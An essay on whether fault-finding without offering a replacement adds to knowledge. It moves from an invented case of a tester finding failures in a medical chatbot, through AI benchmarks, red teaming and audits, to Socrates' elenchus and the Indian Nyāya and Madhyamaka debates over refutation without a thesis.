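# Criticism without a replacement: what fault-finders contribute to knowledge, and how to judge their work in AI evaluation

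## The complaint that a critic offers nothing better

Criticism without a replacement shows that a claim, a test or a system is faulty and puts nothing in its place. A scientist may show that a theory gets a prediction wrong without having a theory of her own, and a reviewer may find a gap in a proof without knowing how to fill it. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether such critics contribute to knowledge or only get in the way of those who do. The disagreement matters in practice in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), where some people have the job of finding out how a system fails and others of fixing it. Here, a *fault-finder* is anyone whose contribution is to show a flaw, and a *builder* is anyone who makes and defends the thing being criticized.

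An invented case shows what the two sides disagree about. A firm sells a chatbot that answers medical questions from the public, and the firm claims that the chatbot never gives drug doses for children. An outside tester spends an afternoon with it and publishes three conversations in which it does. She proposes no fix, does not know how the chatbot works inside, and has never built one.

The firm's engineers are annoyed, and they have reason to be. Any program that converses freely will sometimes go wrong, so they learn little from hearing that this one did. The tester found the three conversations in an afternoon, but getting the chatbot to work properly in every conversation may take a year, if anyone can do it at all. A parent with a feverish child at two in the morning who doesn't use the chatbot will use a search engine, rely on a half-remembered leaflet, or guess from the adult dose.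 The tester hasn't examined these alternatives, so her list of faults doesn't settle which option the parent should choose. She also runs no risk of similar criticism, because she hasn't built a chatbot for others to test.

The complaint is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus makes it against Socrates. *Universal Love III*, a chapter from the Mohist school of ancient China, says that whoever criticises others must have something to replace them. Another version of the complaint concerns the supply of new work. *Or, On The Willful Destruction Of Gardens Of Collaborative Inquiry*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a comment about a time when members posted little and some commenters wanted to be even harsher to authors so that they would write better things. The writer of the comment thought the forum had lost the balance between producing ideas and weeding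 them out. Similarly, the chatbot firm might respond to criticism by no longer making claims that an outsider can check.

The tester can reply that the firm claimed its chatbot never gives drug doses for children, yet it gave them in three conversations. The claim is therefore false, whether or not anyone can repair the chatbot. In the lecture *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss (2012) imagines that an incompetent surgeon has killed his aunt in what was supposed to be a routine operation. Geuss could not say what, physiologically, would have kept her alive, or how to perform the procedure, but he has grounds to criticise the surgeon because she ought not to be dead.

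Requiring critics to offer a repair would also limit who can criticise. Only the firm can retrain its chatbot, so only the firm's staff could criticise it. Geuss observes that people can call for constructive criticism as a way to shift the burden of proof onto the critic. He imagines someone who criticises the directors of British Petroleum for a wasteful and polluting policy. The directors reply that if they changed it they would go bankrupt and Shell would take their place, so the criticism is not constructive. They may be right about the market, but they are using "constructive" to mean something they could do while remaining directors of an oil company. The chatbot firm could reject a suggestion to stop selling the chatbot on the same ground.

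Still, the short answer establishes only that the claim is false, which does not help the parent at two in the morning. Geuss does not dismiss the demand for constructive criticism either. He thinks that in politics it can be a laudable reminder that somebody has to ask what to do, and that nobody can settle in advance whether it is right to make the demand or to refuse it.

### What an alternative can be

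Part of the trouble is that "alternative" can mean any of four things a critic might offer in place of what she criticises.

She might have a rival theory, an account of what is true instead. The firm may believe that its chatbot recognises when a question concerns a child and then declines to give a dose. A rival theory would be that the chatbot reacts only to certain words, such as "child" or "baby", and otherwise has no grasp of age. That theory would explain the three failures and help the tester find more. Her finding goes much less far, since it only contradicts the firm's claim.

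When the engineers ask for something better, they usually mean a repaired chatbot that does what the firm claimed this one does. Geuss distinguishes three levels of what a critic might have to supply. To criticise at all, she has to say what is wrong with the object. A weak demand for constructiveness also requires her to describe concretely how things would have to be for the criticism to no longer apply. A strong demand further requires her to tell the people responsible what steps to take. The tester has said what is wrong with the chatbot. With some thought she could also write the replies it should have given, but she couldn't tell the engineers how to retrain it.

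A repair must also be better than what it replaces, which is hard to judge because the old thing usually did more than one job. Geuss points out that chopsticks can replace a spoon for eating rice but not soup. The firm could stop its chatbot from giving doses by blocking every reply that contains a number, but then the chatbot couldn't tell a parent what temperature counts as a fever.

A better test would show beforehand whether the chatbot gives such doses. Presumably the firm ran some test before it wrote "never". If that test used only single questions, and the tester's conversations all ran to a dozen exchanges, she has found a gap in the firm's testing as well as a fault in its chatbot. Three conversations are too few to be a test, but the firm can learn from them what kind of case to add to its own.

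Finally, there is another course of action, which people could take without understanding or changing the chatbot. The firm could remove it from the pages meant for parents and print the number of a night pharmacist there, or it could keep selling the chatbot but drop the word "never".

A critic can have one of these and lack another. The tester has no theory and no repair, but she can still advise ringing a pharmacist. A paediatrician who has never heard of a language model could give the same advice with more authority. The engineer who blocks all numbers has a repair of a sort but no theory of what went wrong. A researcher might understand exactly why the chatbot fails and still be unable to fix it.

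The complaint against the tester therefore depends on whether she lacks an alternative course of action or a repaired system. The point about the parent who must use something tonight calls for the first, while the point about how hard fixing is concerns the second. Anyone who confuses the two ends up asking the tester for a new chatbot when a pharmacist's telephone number might be enough. The pharmacist's line could be busy, though, and somebody would have to find out whether parents who ring it give fewer wrong doses than parents who ask the chatbot. The engineers are right that the three conversations don't show this.

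### Truth, knowledge and credit

Suppose the head of engineering tells the tester that her work is worthless, and she replies that it is correct. Both could be right, because their argument mixes three questions: whether the criticism is true, whether it adds to knowledge, and whether its author deserves credit.

Whether the tester's criticism is true depends on the conversations and on exactly what the firm claimed. She could have mistaken a dog for a child, or opened a different firm's product. If the firm claimed that conversations never contain a child's dose, one genuine example refutes the claim. If it claimed that fewer than one in ten thousand do, three examples out of an unknown number of conversations would not refute it. Her skills and motives matter only as reasons to check her transcripts more or less carefully.

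A criticism's *epistemic value* is its contribution to true belief, justified confidence or understanding, as distinct from its practical use. This value depends on what people already knew. If a hospital bought the chatbot because it believed the firm's claim, the three conversations correct a false belief. If the firm already has forty such conversations on file, it learns very little from three more, even though they are true. The engineers' remark that every chatbot goes wrong somewhere has some force, because a fault that everybody expected is less informative than a surprising one. A false criticism can also lead to knowledge by luck, as when an engineer checks the logs because of the report about the dog and finds a case involving a real child.

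Credit depends on what the person did. A father who stumbles on the fault while looking after his son may reveal as much as a tester who searched for a month, but few people would give him as much credit. A tester who searches carefully and finds nothing may still deserve a good deal of credit. A tester may deserve less if she publishes a dangerous dose without warning anyone.

The argument that finding faults is easy and fixing them is hard is mostly about credit. It may justify paying the engineer more than the tester, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is safe. This fits Geuss's view that people's unease about purely negative criticism usually comes from suspecting that the critic is shirking a responsibility, which is a moral suspicion more than a doubt about knowledge.

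### Benchmarks, defences, red teaming and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For the medical chatbot, it might consist of 500 written questions from parents, with a point for every reply that contains no dose. Because every chatbot gets the same questions, anyone can compare their scores directly and give next year's version the same test. But full marks only show that a chatbot gave no dose in reply to those 500 questions. Whether they show anything about real parents depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, which is how well it measures the ability people take it to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with trials that randomly assign people to have access to an AI system or not, then measure what difference the access makes to them.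 A trial of the chatbot could count the wrong doses that parents actually gave, which a benchmark of any size cannot do.

A defence is anything builders add to a system to keep it from behaving badly, whether by accident or because a user is trying to make it. The firm might train the chatbot on examples of good refusals. It might also add a second program that reads each reply and holds back any that contains a child's dose. Builders often stack several defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Every defence comes with a claim, written or not, that a certain kind of bad behaviour will rarely or never get past it. An attack is an attempt to get past the defence. An attacker who has no stronger defence to offer is in the tester's position.

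Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an AI system behaves badly. Much like the tester in her afternoon, a red-teamer chooses each message based on the chatbot's last reply instead of working from a fixed list. People use the term loosely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about how researchers compare attacks on AI systems, cites the complaint that it is unclear which practices count as red teaming, now that automated methods have blurred the line between it and safety benchmarks. The paper also distinguishes work that produces examples of bad behaviour from work that tries to measure it. The tester's conversations are examples, so nobody can tell from them how many of the next thousand parents will get a dose. Anthropic, an AI company, has similarly described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative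 evaluation.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as one part of a larger programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It recommends that red teams look beyond a system's immediate output to its slower effects on users and society. For the chatbot, that would mean asking whether parents who use it stop ringing the doctor.

An audit is a formal check of a system, an organisation or a document against a standard or against what someone has claimed for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that third parties audit the leading AI companies. These auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have access to non-public information, so they would typically see more than a red-teamer working from outside. The proposal sets out four levels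 of assurance, from a time-limited check of a system to continuous verification that can withstand deception. An auditor at the chatbot firm might read the logs of past conversations and the records of how the word "never" got into the brochure. People also audit benchmarks, by going through the questions and checking whether the answer key is right.

Fault-finders differ in what they criticise. Red-teamers look for bad behaviour in a whole system, and attack researchers look for a way past a particular defence. Benchmark auditors check the test rather than the systems tested on it. Replicators repeat a published experiment, such as the firm's trial with parents, to see whether the result holds. Sceptics of an approach go furthest. One might hold that no chatbot of this kind, however often the firm repairs it, will ever be fit to advise parents about medicines. The demand for something better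 is much harder for some of these critics to meet than for others. A benchmark auditor who finds a wrong answer in the key can often supply the right one, but the sceptic would have to come up with a different way of building such systems.

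## How the Socratic elenchus works and what it can prove

Thrasymachus complained about a way of arguing that Socrates uses in many of Plato's dialogues. Socrates asks someone with a reputation for wisdom to define something, such as courage or piety, then uses the person's other beliefs to refute the answer. Scholars call this method the *elenchus*, after a Greek word for refuting people or putting them to the test. Socrates says he doesn't know the answer himself, and the conversation usually ends without one, so the elenchus is a clear case of criticism without a replacement.

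A typical elenchus has four steps. The respondent asserts a thesis, p. Socrates gets him to agree, through further questions, to other statements, q and r. Socrates then points out that if q and r are true, p must be false, and the respondent sees no way to avoid this conclusion. He is then at a loss, because he thought he knew the answer and now cannot give one. The Greek word for this state is *aporia*, roughly "having no way through".

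Socrates also insists that respondents say what they think. When the sophist Protagoras offers to grant him a point to keep the discussion moving, Socrates objects that he wants to test the two of them, not an "if". A respondent who grants q out of politeness can take it back once Socrates uses it against p, which leaves his belief in p unchallenged.

Plato's *Laches* has a short example. Two fathers are wondering whether their sons should learn to fight in armour, and they consult two generals, Laches and Nicias. Socrates suggests that they first say what courage is. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Laches thinks this is easy: a courageous man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates reminds him of the Scythian horsemen, who fight while retreating, and of the Spartans at Plataea, who fled from the Persian shield-bearers and turned on them once their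 ranks had broken. He also wants an answer that covers courage at sea, in illness and in poverty. Laches tries again and says that courage is "a certain endurance of the soul". Socrates then gets him to agree to two more statements, which gives three in all:

- p: Courage is endurance of the soul.
- q: Courage is always something noble.
- r: Endurance combined with folly is harmful, and so it is not noble.

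Together, q and r imply that foolish endurance is not courage, so courage can't simply be endurance. Laches gives up p without a struggle and loses little by doing so, because he can fall back on the thesis that courage is wise endurance.

Socrates asks what such endurance has to be wise about. A man who keeps spending money because he knows he will make more isn't courageous, and nor is a doctor who keeps refusing a drink to a patient with inflamed lungs. Socrates describes a soldier who holds out because he knows that help is coming, that his side is stronger and that it has the better ground. Laches thinks an enemy soldier who stands up to this man is more courageous. He also thinks people who dive into wells without knowing how are more courageous than expert divers. But the enemy soldier and the unskilled divers are also more foolish, and Laches has agreed that foolish endurance is harmful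 and base, so he now seems to be calling something base courage. A little later, he complains that he has the idea of courage in his mind but can't put it into words.

Laches could have rejected r here, the claim that foolish endurance is never noble, which Socrates had used to defeat the definition of courage as endurance. If the unskilled diver is both foolish and courageous, some foolish endurance is noble, and the argument against that definition fails. Laches could also have said that a poor diver isn't foolish to go in after a drowning child. Neither he nor Socrates considers these replies.

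### Why give up p?

The philosopher Gregory Vlastos raised the general problem in his 1983 paper *The Socratic Elenchus*. Most later work on Socrates' method responds to it, as Wolfsdorf recounts in his survey *Socratic Philosophizing*. When Laches agrees that q and r entail the negation of p, he learns that p, q and r cannot all be true. This rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false, and p is true in three of the seven that remain. Logic alone therefore gives Laches no reason to drop p rather than q or r. Similarly, when a prediction fails, a physicist can't tell by logic alone which assumption to drop (Duhem's problem).

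Yet Socrates often talks as if he had shown that p is false, most boldly in the *Gorgias*. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, holds there that suffering injustice is worse than doing it, but admits that doing it is more shameful. He also agrees that whatever is more shameful must be more painful or more harmful. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful, and therefore worse. Socrates claims to have proved this.

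According to Vlastos, Socrates could claim a proof because he relied on two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

Assumptions A and B together imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. Suppose one of them were false. By A, he would also have true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would contradict one another, which B rules out. So if Socrates himself believes q and r, they are true and p is false. Assumption A also explains why he needn't worry about a respondent who gives up q to save p. That respondent would still have other true beliefs that conflict with p, and Socrates could look for those.

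The *Gorgias* contains a test of this. Callicles, who takes over from Polus, says that Polus called doing injustice more shameful than suffering it only out of embarrassment, and he refuses to make the same admission. Socrates has already warned Callicles that unless he can refute the claim about injustice, he will disagree with himself all his life. Socrates then has to argue from other things Callicles believes, and he does catch him in contradictions. But Callicles loses patience, and for a while Socrates has to answer his own questions. By the time Socrates says that arguments of iron and adamant hold his conclusions in place, Callicles has more or less stopped taking part. Callicles later says that Socrates seems to be right but that he isn't quite convinced.

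Even if Callicles had given in, A would be hard to justify. Vlastos supposed that Socrates had learnt A from experience, because he always managed to find the contradiction. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith replied that an elenchus only reveals a conflict between beliefs, so however many people Socrates refutes, he doesn't find out that any of them had the true beliefs A requires. Richard Kraut thought it would be arrogant of Socrates to believe A. A stubborn respondent could keep rejecting premises until Socrates ran out of arguments.

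There is more to say for B, because Socrates' views have survived many conversations. Kraut, however, believes Socrates when he says he is perplexed about virtue, and a perplexed man probably has some beliefs that conflict. Brickhouse and Smith also found that even if A and B are both true, Socrates could still have a false moral belief. Suppose he believes, wrongly, that soldiers should obey every order and, rightly, that nobody should burn down a peaceful village. The two beliefs are consistent until he learns the non-moral fact that a general has ordered soldiers to burn one down. Ronald Polansky raised a different difficulty. If Socrates could be sure that his moral beliefs were true, an elenchus would teach him nothing about morality, and he could use it only to pass on what he already believed.

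Vlastos soon conceded to Kraut that there is no evidence for A outside the *Gorgias*. He now thought the Socrates of the earlier dialogues simply chose premises that seemed reasonable and that his respondents were unlikely to take back. Plato did not begin to ask what justified the method until the *Gorgias*.

Kraut saw no special problem to solve, because every argument has premises that it doesn't prove, and many of Socrates' premises are plausible enough to need no defence until somebody finds a reason to doubt them. John Cooper takes a similar view in *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says Socrates treats what he and the respondent have agreed as a firm basis for thought and action, though anyone who can challenge it remains free to do so. Brickhouse and Smith later added that if Socrates' conversations keep leading people with very different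 outlooks to the same view, he has some evidence for it that he couldn't have got from one conversation.

This is probably the best defence of Socrates' habit of rejecting p, but it implies that some of his refutations are much stronger than others. Few Greek generals would have denied that courage is noble, but it was much easier to doubt that foolish endurance is never noble, as Laches' own answer about the divers shows. Socrates' case against defining courage as endurance is therefore weaker than his easy victory suggests.

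### Testing what the respondent knows

Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, argues that Socrates doesn't claim to have shown that p is false. On this reading, Socrates requires only that the respondent believe q and r and be aware of believing them. When Laches says that the unskilled diver is more courageous and asks what else anyone could say, Socrates replies that one could say nothing else, if one thinks so. But Laches also believes p, and Socrates gives no sign that he ranks q and r above it, so he can't conclude that p is the false one.

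Socrates can still conclude that Laches doesn't know what courage is. Someone who knew would have consistent beliefs about it, and Laches doesn't. Socrates can make this argument without knowing which of Laches' beliefs is false or what courage is. If Benson is right, Socrates adds something to knowledge without replacing anything, though what he learns is a fact about Laches rather than about courage.

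This fits the account Socrates gives at his trial in the *Apology*. The oracle at Delphi had declared that nobody was wiser than Socrates, so he questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen, looking for someone wiser. Benson finds 21 people in the dialogues whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant.

It is less clear that consistency is necessary for knowledge. People can have muddled views on a subject and still know plenty about it. The philosopher Peter Geach objected that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use. Earlier in the dialogue Laches praises Socrates' conduct in the retreat from Delium, and presumably he knows that Socrates was brave there. Benson replies that Socrates means a more demanding kind of knowledge than the ordinary one. On that reading the argument is sound,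 but its conclusion is weaker. Laches lacks an expert's systematic grasp of courage, but he may still be able to recognise it on a battlefield.

The *Gorgias* is a difficulty for Benson's reading, because Socrates says outright there that he has proved something. Benson thinks the dialogue isn't typical, since Socrates is mainly defending a thesis of his own. Other scholars doubt that Socrates has a single method. In a review of the essay collection *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, O'Connor reports that its contributors answer no. Several of them think that Socrates' ways of arguing are too varied for a single theory to cover. He may well be refuting a thesis in one conversation and challenging an expert's claim to knowledge in the next.

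### From consistency to truth

If Laches goes home and gets rid of the contradiction, he might drop a false belief, or he might drop a true one and keep his mistake. In his 1985 lecture *Plato's Philosopher*, Davidson finds little comfort in mere consistency because removing contradictions may as easily reduce our knowledge as increase it.

Davidson nevertheless thought that the elenchus can lead to truth only with something very like Vlastos's assumption A. Suppose everyone has true moral beliefs that he cannot give up, and each of his false ones conflicts with at least one of them. If Laches drops a true belief and keeps a false one, the false one will later conflict with something else he believes. If he keeps removing contradictions, he will eventually be left with only true beliefs. Davidson found no argument for this assumption in the *Gorgias* or in any earlier dialogue.

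In the *Meno*, Plato has Socrates suggest that the soul knew everything before birth and that what we call learning is recollection. Vlastos regarded this as a new way to rescue the elenchus after Plato had lost faith in it. In the full text of the lecture, which opens *Plato's Philebus* (1990), Davidson argues that the theory of recollection entails the assumption of the *Gorgias*. Both imply that everyone holds enough truth for the removal of contradictions to remove error as well. Davidson also suggests that Plato returned to the elenchus late in life, though he says it would be foolish to try to demonstrate this. Even if the assumption is true, it concerns what happens after all the contradictions have gone, so it wouldn't help Laches decide which belief to drop when he finds that his beliefs conflict.

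Matthews (2009), in *Whatever Became of the Socratic Elenchus?*, expects less of the method. Socrates needs counterexamples to test a definition of courage, so he must be able to recognise courageous acts. But he wanted a definition partly because without one we can't tell which acts are courageous. Matthews concludes that the elenchus can refute theses reached in some other way but cannot by itself produce a viable one. Its proper role is to prepare for theory, which would explain why Plato mostly gave it up once he wanted theories.

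Laches' conversation only partly supports this. He calls the unskilled diver courageous without having a definition, and that judgment is enough to get him into difficulty. He would need to know that he was right about the diver only if he wanted to establish a definition. The refutation also leads to his next definition, because once he has agreed that foolish endurance isn't noble, wise endurance is the obvious one to try. A refutation can therefore suggest a replacement even when the critic has none to offer, although this one fails about a page later.

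### Thrasymachus, Clitophon and Meno

Plato's characters make several complaints about Socrates. In Book I of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus tells him that if he really wants to know what justice is, he should answer questions as well as ask them, since asking is easier. He wants a precise answer, so he forbids Socrates to say that justice is the beneficial or the profitable. Socrates protests that he can't state what he doesn't know, and compares Thrasymachus to someone who asks what twelve is but refuses to accept twice six or three times four. Thrasymachus also complains that Socrates goes about learning from others and doesn't even thank them. Socrates replies that he has no money and can only offer praise. Thrasymachus then defines justice as the advantage of the stronger.

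Socrates' reply justifies his refusal to give an answer, because a man who doesn't know what justice is would only mislead people by pretending to. But it doesn't show that people are better off for talking to him. At the end of Book I he says he has learnt nothing from the discussion, since he still doesn't know what justice is. Plato seems to have thought that Thrasymachus had a point, because he then has Glaucon complain that Thrasymachus gave in too soon, and has Socrates spend most of the remaining nine books developing a theory.

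The *Clitophon*, a short dialogue attributed to Plato, though some scholars doubt he wrote it, has a more sympathetic critic. Clitophon admires the speeches in which Socrates urges people to care about virtue, and he wants to know what to do next. Socrates' companions tell him that justice produces what is beneficial or useful, but the same could be said of any craft. Socrates himself says that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, but then it turns out that a just man harms nobody. Clitophon concludes that Socrates either doesn't know what justice is or won't share it, and he plans to go to Thrasymachus instead. He still thinks Socrates is invaluable to people who don't yet care about virtue, but almost an obstacle to those who already do.

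Socrates makes no reply, and the dialogue ends there. The complaint is hard to answer because Clitophon already accepts what he can learn from refutation. *Clitophon's Challenge* (Benson, 2015) opens with the complaint and then turns to the method of hypothesis in the *Meno*, the *Phaedo* and the *Republic*. In those dialogues Socrates provisionally adopts a claim and works out what follows from it, so he does more than refute other people.

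Meno complains that being refuted has left him unable to say what virtue is, though he says he has made countless speeches about it to large audiences. He compares Socrates to the torpedo fish, a ray that numbs whoever touches it. Socrates accepts the comparison only if the fish is numb as well, because he is as perplexed as anyone.

Plato answers with an experiment in which Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and so an area of four square feet, and asks one of Meno's slaves how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The slave says four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates asks Meno whether numbing the slave has harmed him. Earlier the slave would cheerfully have told a crowd that a square of double the area needs sides of double the length, and he had no reason to look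 for a better answer. Now he is willing to search. After more questions, he finds that the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square. The diagonal cuts that square into two triangles of two square feet each, and the square on the diagonal consists of four such triangles, so its area is eight square feet.

The slave does learn something, but the refutation accounts for only part of it. *Gregory Vlastos' Socrates and Nietzsche's Critique of Metaphysics* quotes Vlastos as holding that the elenchus convicts the slave of error and can do nothing more for him. To get him to the answer, Socrates has to stop acting as an opponent. Socrates also already knows the answer and can show it by drawing the diagonal, but courage, the subject of the *Laches*, cannot be drawn. The slave's mistake is also unusually easy to expose, because he can count the squares and is not tempted to doubt the count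 instead of his guess. Numbness may well be necessary for someone who is sure of a false answer, but of the seven people Benson lists as admitting their ignorance, only Meno and the slave go on talking with Socrates afterwards.

In the *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea defends refutation by comparing it to a purge. Doctors believe that food does the body no good until they have removed whatever is blocking it. Similarly, he says, people can't benefit from learning while they wrongly believe they already know. Someone has to question them, set their opinions side by side and show that they conflict. They will then become angry with themselves and gentler towards others. The comparison shows how Socrates' questioning can be useful, but it also supports Clitophon's point, because people still need to be taught after they have been refuted.

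Plato's portrait of Laches supports only half of the visitor's prediction. Laches is annoyed with himself and willing to go on searching. But when Nicias proposes that courage is a kind of knowledge, Laches accuses him of babbling, and Socrates has to suggest that they instruct Nicias instead of abusing him. Nicias remarks that Laches wants to see him refuted because Laches has just been refuted himself. Fiore (2020), in *Honesty, Shame, Courage*, reads the elenchus as a form of moral education in which shame makes people admit what they really believe and courage keeps them searching. Laches has the courage, but he seems to deal with the shame by attacking his friend.

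Socrates gives his fullest answer in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where he compares himself to a midwife. Greek midwives were past childbearing, and Socrates says that he is barren too, never having given birth to any wisdom. People reproach him for questioning others while asserting nothing, and he admits they are right. His skill lies in helping others give birth to their ideas and in testing whether the offspring is genuine or a phantom. Being barren doesn't stop him from helping with the birth. But the testing still has Vlastos's problem, because contradictions can show that something is wrong with a young man's ideas but cannot show that an idea which survives is true.

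The young mathematician Theaetetus offers three main definitions of knowledge, and all of them fail. Socrates tells him that if he has new ideas, they will be better because of this examination. If he doesn't, he will at least be gentler with other people, because he won't think he knows what he doesn't know. Socrates says his art can do only this.

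## Refuting a view while defending none

Socrates refuted other people's definitions of courage, but he also wanted to find a correct one. In ancient India, logicians of the Nyāya school used the term *vitaṇḍā* for what a debater does when he only wants to refute. Translators call it "wrangling" or "destructive criticism". The *Nyāya-sūtra*, a manual from the first centuries CE that tradition credits to the sage Gautama, defines it as one of three forms of debate (1.2.1–3).

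In *vāda*, or discussion, two people take opposite positions on the same subject. Each argues for his own and against the other's from recognised sources of knowledge, such as perception and inference, and neither may contradict the doctrines he accepts. A full argument has five parts, as in this example: there is fire on the hill; because there is smoke; where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; the hill is smoky in this way; so there is fire on the hill. The discussion continues until one position is refuted and the other established. The commentators' model is a teacher and a pupil who want the truth and don't mind which of them is right.

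*Jalpa*, or disputation, follows the same pattern, but both sides want to win and may also use tricks such as the quibble. For example, someone says that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one, and his opponent objects that the boy has only one blanket, not nine, because *nava* also means "nine". Disputation becomes vitaṇḍā when one side doesn't try to establish a position of its own.

Indian philosophers argued for centuries about whether sound is eternal. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the *Nyāya-sūtra* in about the fifth century, considers the argument that sound is eternal because it is intangible. In the translation by Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya (1967), he objects that knowledge is also intangible but does not last. In a discussion, the critic would then have to argue that sound is not eternal, perhaps because it has a cause, as a pot does, whereas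 a wrangler could stop after the objection about knowledge.

A passage near the end of Book IV describes someone who argues without a position of his own but isn't trying to win. It recommends friendly discussion with pupils, teachers, fellow students and other learned people who bear no ill will, and sūtra 4.2.48 adds that a person who wants to know something may hold such a discussion without a counter-position. Preisendanz (2000), in *Debate and Independent Reasoning vs. Tradition*, thinks the wording may even mean that this is the better way. Vātsyāyana explains, in the translation published as *Nyaya-Bhasya*, that such a person says he wants to learn and then corrects his own views without trying to establish a theory, so he is more a learner than a refuter. The definitions in Book I don't allow for such a person, and Preisendanz concludes that the compilers took the passage from another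 text.

The next sūtra compares disputation and wrangling to the thorny branches people put around seedlings to protect them. On this view, a wrangler discovers nothing, but he can protect others' discoveries against bad arguments. Preisendanz infers from the comparison that a dispassionate debater who uses these methods for that purpose does nothing wrong.

Early Indian debaters who mainly wanted to win may have helped to improve the theory of proof. Besides quibbles, the *Nyāya-sūtra* allows a disputant to use rejoinders called *jātis*, which modern scholars have usually translated as "futile" or "false" rejoinders. Prets (2001) disagrees with this view of them in *Futile and False Rejoinders, Sophistical Arguments and Early Indian Logic*. In one of Vātsyāyana's examples, a debater argues that the self moves because it has properties that cause motion, like a lump of earth. His opponent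 replies that the self doesn't move because it is everywhere, like the ether. Each has found one thing that the self resembles, but the method gives a listener no way to tell which resemblance matters. Prets thinks this was a real weakness in early Indian proofs, and that such rejoinders pushed logicians to work out when a reason supports its conclusion. He partly infers this order of events, though he points to a whole chapter of the *Nyāya-sūtra* that catalogues the rejoinders and offers answers to them.

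### Vātsyāyana's dilemma

Vātsyāyana doubted that anyone could be a pure refuter. If someone asks the wrangler what his purpose is and he names a thesis or doctrine as his own, he is no longer a mere wrangler. If he names none, Vātsyāyana says, he is neither an ordinary person nor an expert, so presumably nobody need listen to him. Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya add in brackets that people would think him a lunatic.

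If the wrangler answers that his purpose is to expose the faults in his opponent's view, Vātsyāyana replies that he thereby admits there is someone who explains, someone who learns, a means of explaining and something to explain. If he accepts this, he has views after all, and if he doesn't, his talk of exposing faults makes no sense. Vātsyāyana also applies the dilemma to the wrangler's statements. If they mean something, that meaning is his thesis; otherwise he is babbling.

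This is a good argument against someone who denies everything, because anyone who holds that there are no speakers, listeners or arguments can't consistently offer an argument. Phaṇibhūṣaṇa Tarkavāgīśa, the modern Bengali commentator whom the translators follow, suggests that Vātsyāyana had a school of extreme sceptics in mind.

The wrangler in the debate about sound believes that knowledge is intangible, that it doesn't last, and that the argument from intangibility therefore fails. He can admit all this, and he may have to defend it if his opponent claims that knowledge does last. But he has no view on the question being debated, which is whether sound is eternal. The dilemma works against him only if having any belief counts as having a thesis.

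Vātsyāyana partly recognises this in his comment on the definition of vitaṇḍā. An objector asks why Gautama didn't simply call it debate without a counter-thesis. Vātsyāyana replies that the statements a wrangler uses to refute his opponent *are* his counter-thesis, but that the wrangler doesn't declare a position and try to prove it.

Jayanta, a ninth-century Nyāya philosopher, made the stronger claim that a wrangler accepts a counter-position and implies it without stating it (Keating 2021, *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*). This is true of some refutations. A wrangler who shows that every sound begins and ends has shown that sound isn't eternal, so he can hardly claim to have no opinion about it. But if he only shows that the argument from intangibility is bad, sound may still be eternal for some other reason. He could also refute an argument for the opposite conclusion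 without contradicting himself.

### Nāgārjuna and Śrīharṣa

The most famous philosopher to say he had no thesis was the Buddhist Nāgārjuna, who probably lived in the second or third century, before Vātsyāyana. He held that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has an intrinsic nature, one independent of its causes and of everything else. In his *Vigrahavyāvartanī*, or "Dispeller of Disputes", an opponent objects that the statement "all things are empty" is itself a thing. If the statement is empty, the opponent says, it can't refute anything, just as a fire that doesn't exist can't burn. If it isn't empty, then not all things are empty. Nāgārjuna replies in verse 29 that he would be at fault if he had a thesis, but he has none.

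This is hard to take literally, because the emptiness of all things looks very much like a thesis. Some of his followers did, though, and took it as a refusal to assert anything. The philosopher Bimal Krishna Matilal illustrated such a refusal with the difference between "I don't promise to come" and "I promise not to come". Someone who won't assert that sound is eternal hasn't asserted that it isn't. The Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa, writing around 1400, read the verse more modestly, to mean that Nāgārjuna had no thesis with an intrinsic nature. On that reading he has a thesis, but it is as empty as everything else.

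Nāgārjuna has another answer to the objection that he refutes himself. A cart is empty because it depends on its parts and its makers, but it still carries wood. Similarly, an empty statement can still refute. This answer works even if he has a thesis, so he can't use it to show that pure refutation is possible.

Later Buddhists defended Nāgārjuna with a distinction that Indian grammarians had drawn between two kinds of negation. An *implicative* negation suggests something else in place of what it denies. For example, "fat Devadatta doesn't eat during the day" implies that he eats at night. A *non-implicative* negation only denies. For example, a rule that brahmins must not drink wine leaves open what they should drink. In the sixth century, Bhāviveka read Nāgārjuna's claim that things do not arise from themselves as non-implicative. It does not imply that they arise from other things, and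 Nāgārjuna also denies that they arise from other things, from both, or from no cause.

The distinction is a good answer to anyone who demands a replacement, because it shows that a critic can deny one theory of causation without proposing another. It is less useful against Vātsyāyana, because a person who says that things don't arise from themselves has still made a claim that might be false.

To avoid even that, a critic has to argue only from what his opponent accepts, as Socrates tried to do in the elenchus. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist, recommended this method and criticised Bhāviveka for giving arguments of his own. Its weakness, which Socrates also faced, is that the opponent can give up a premise instead of the view under attack.

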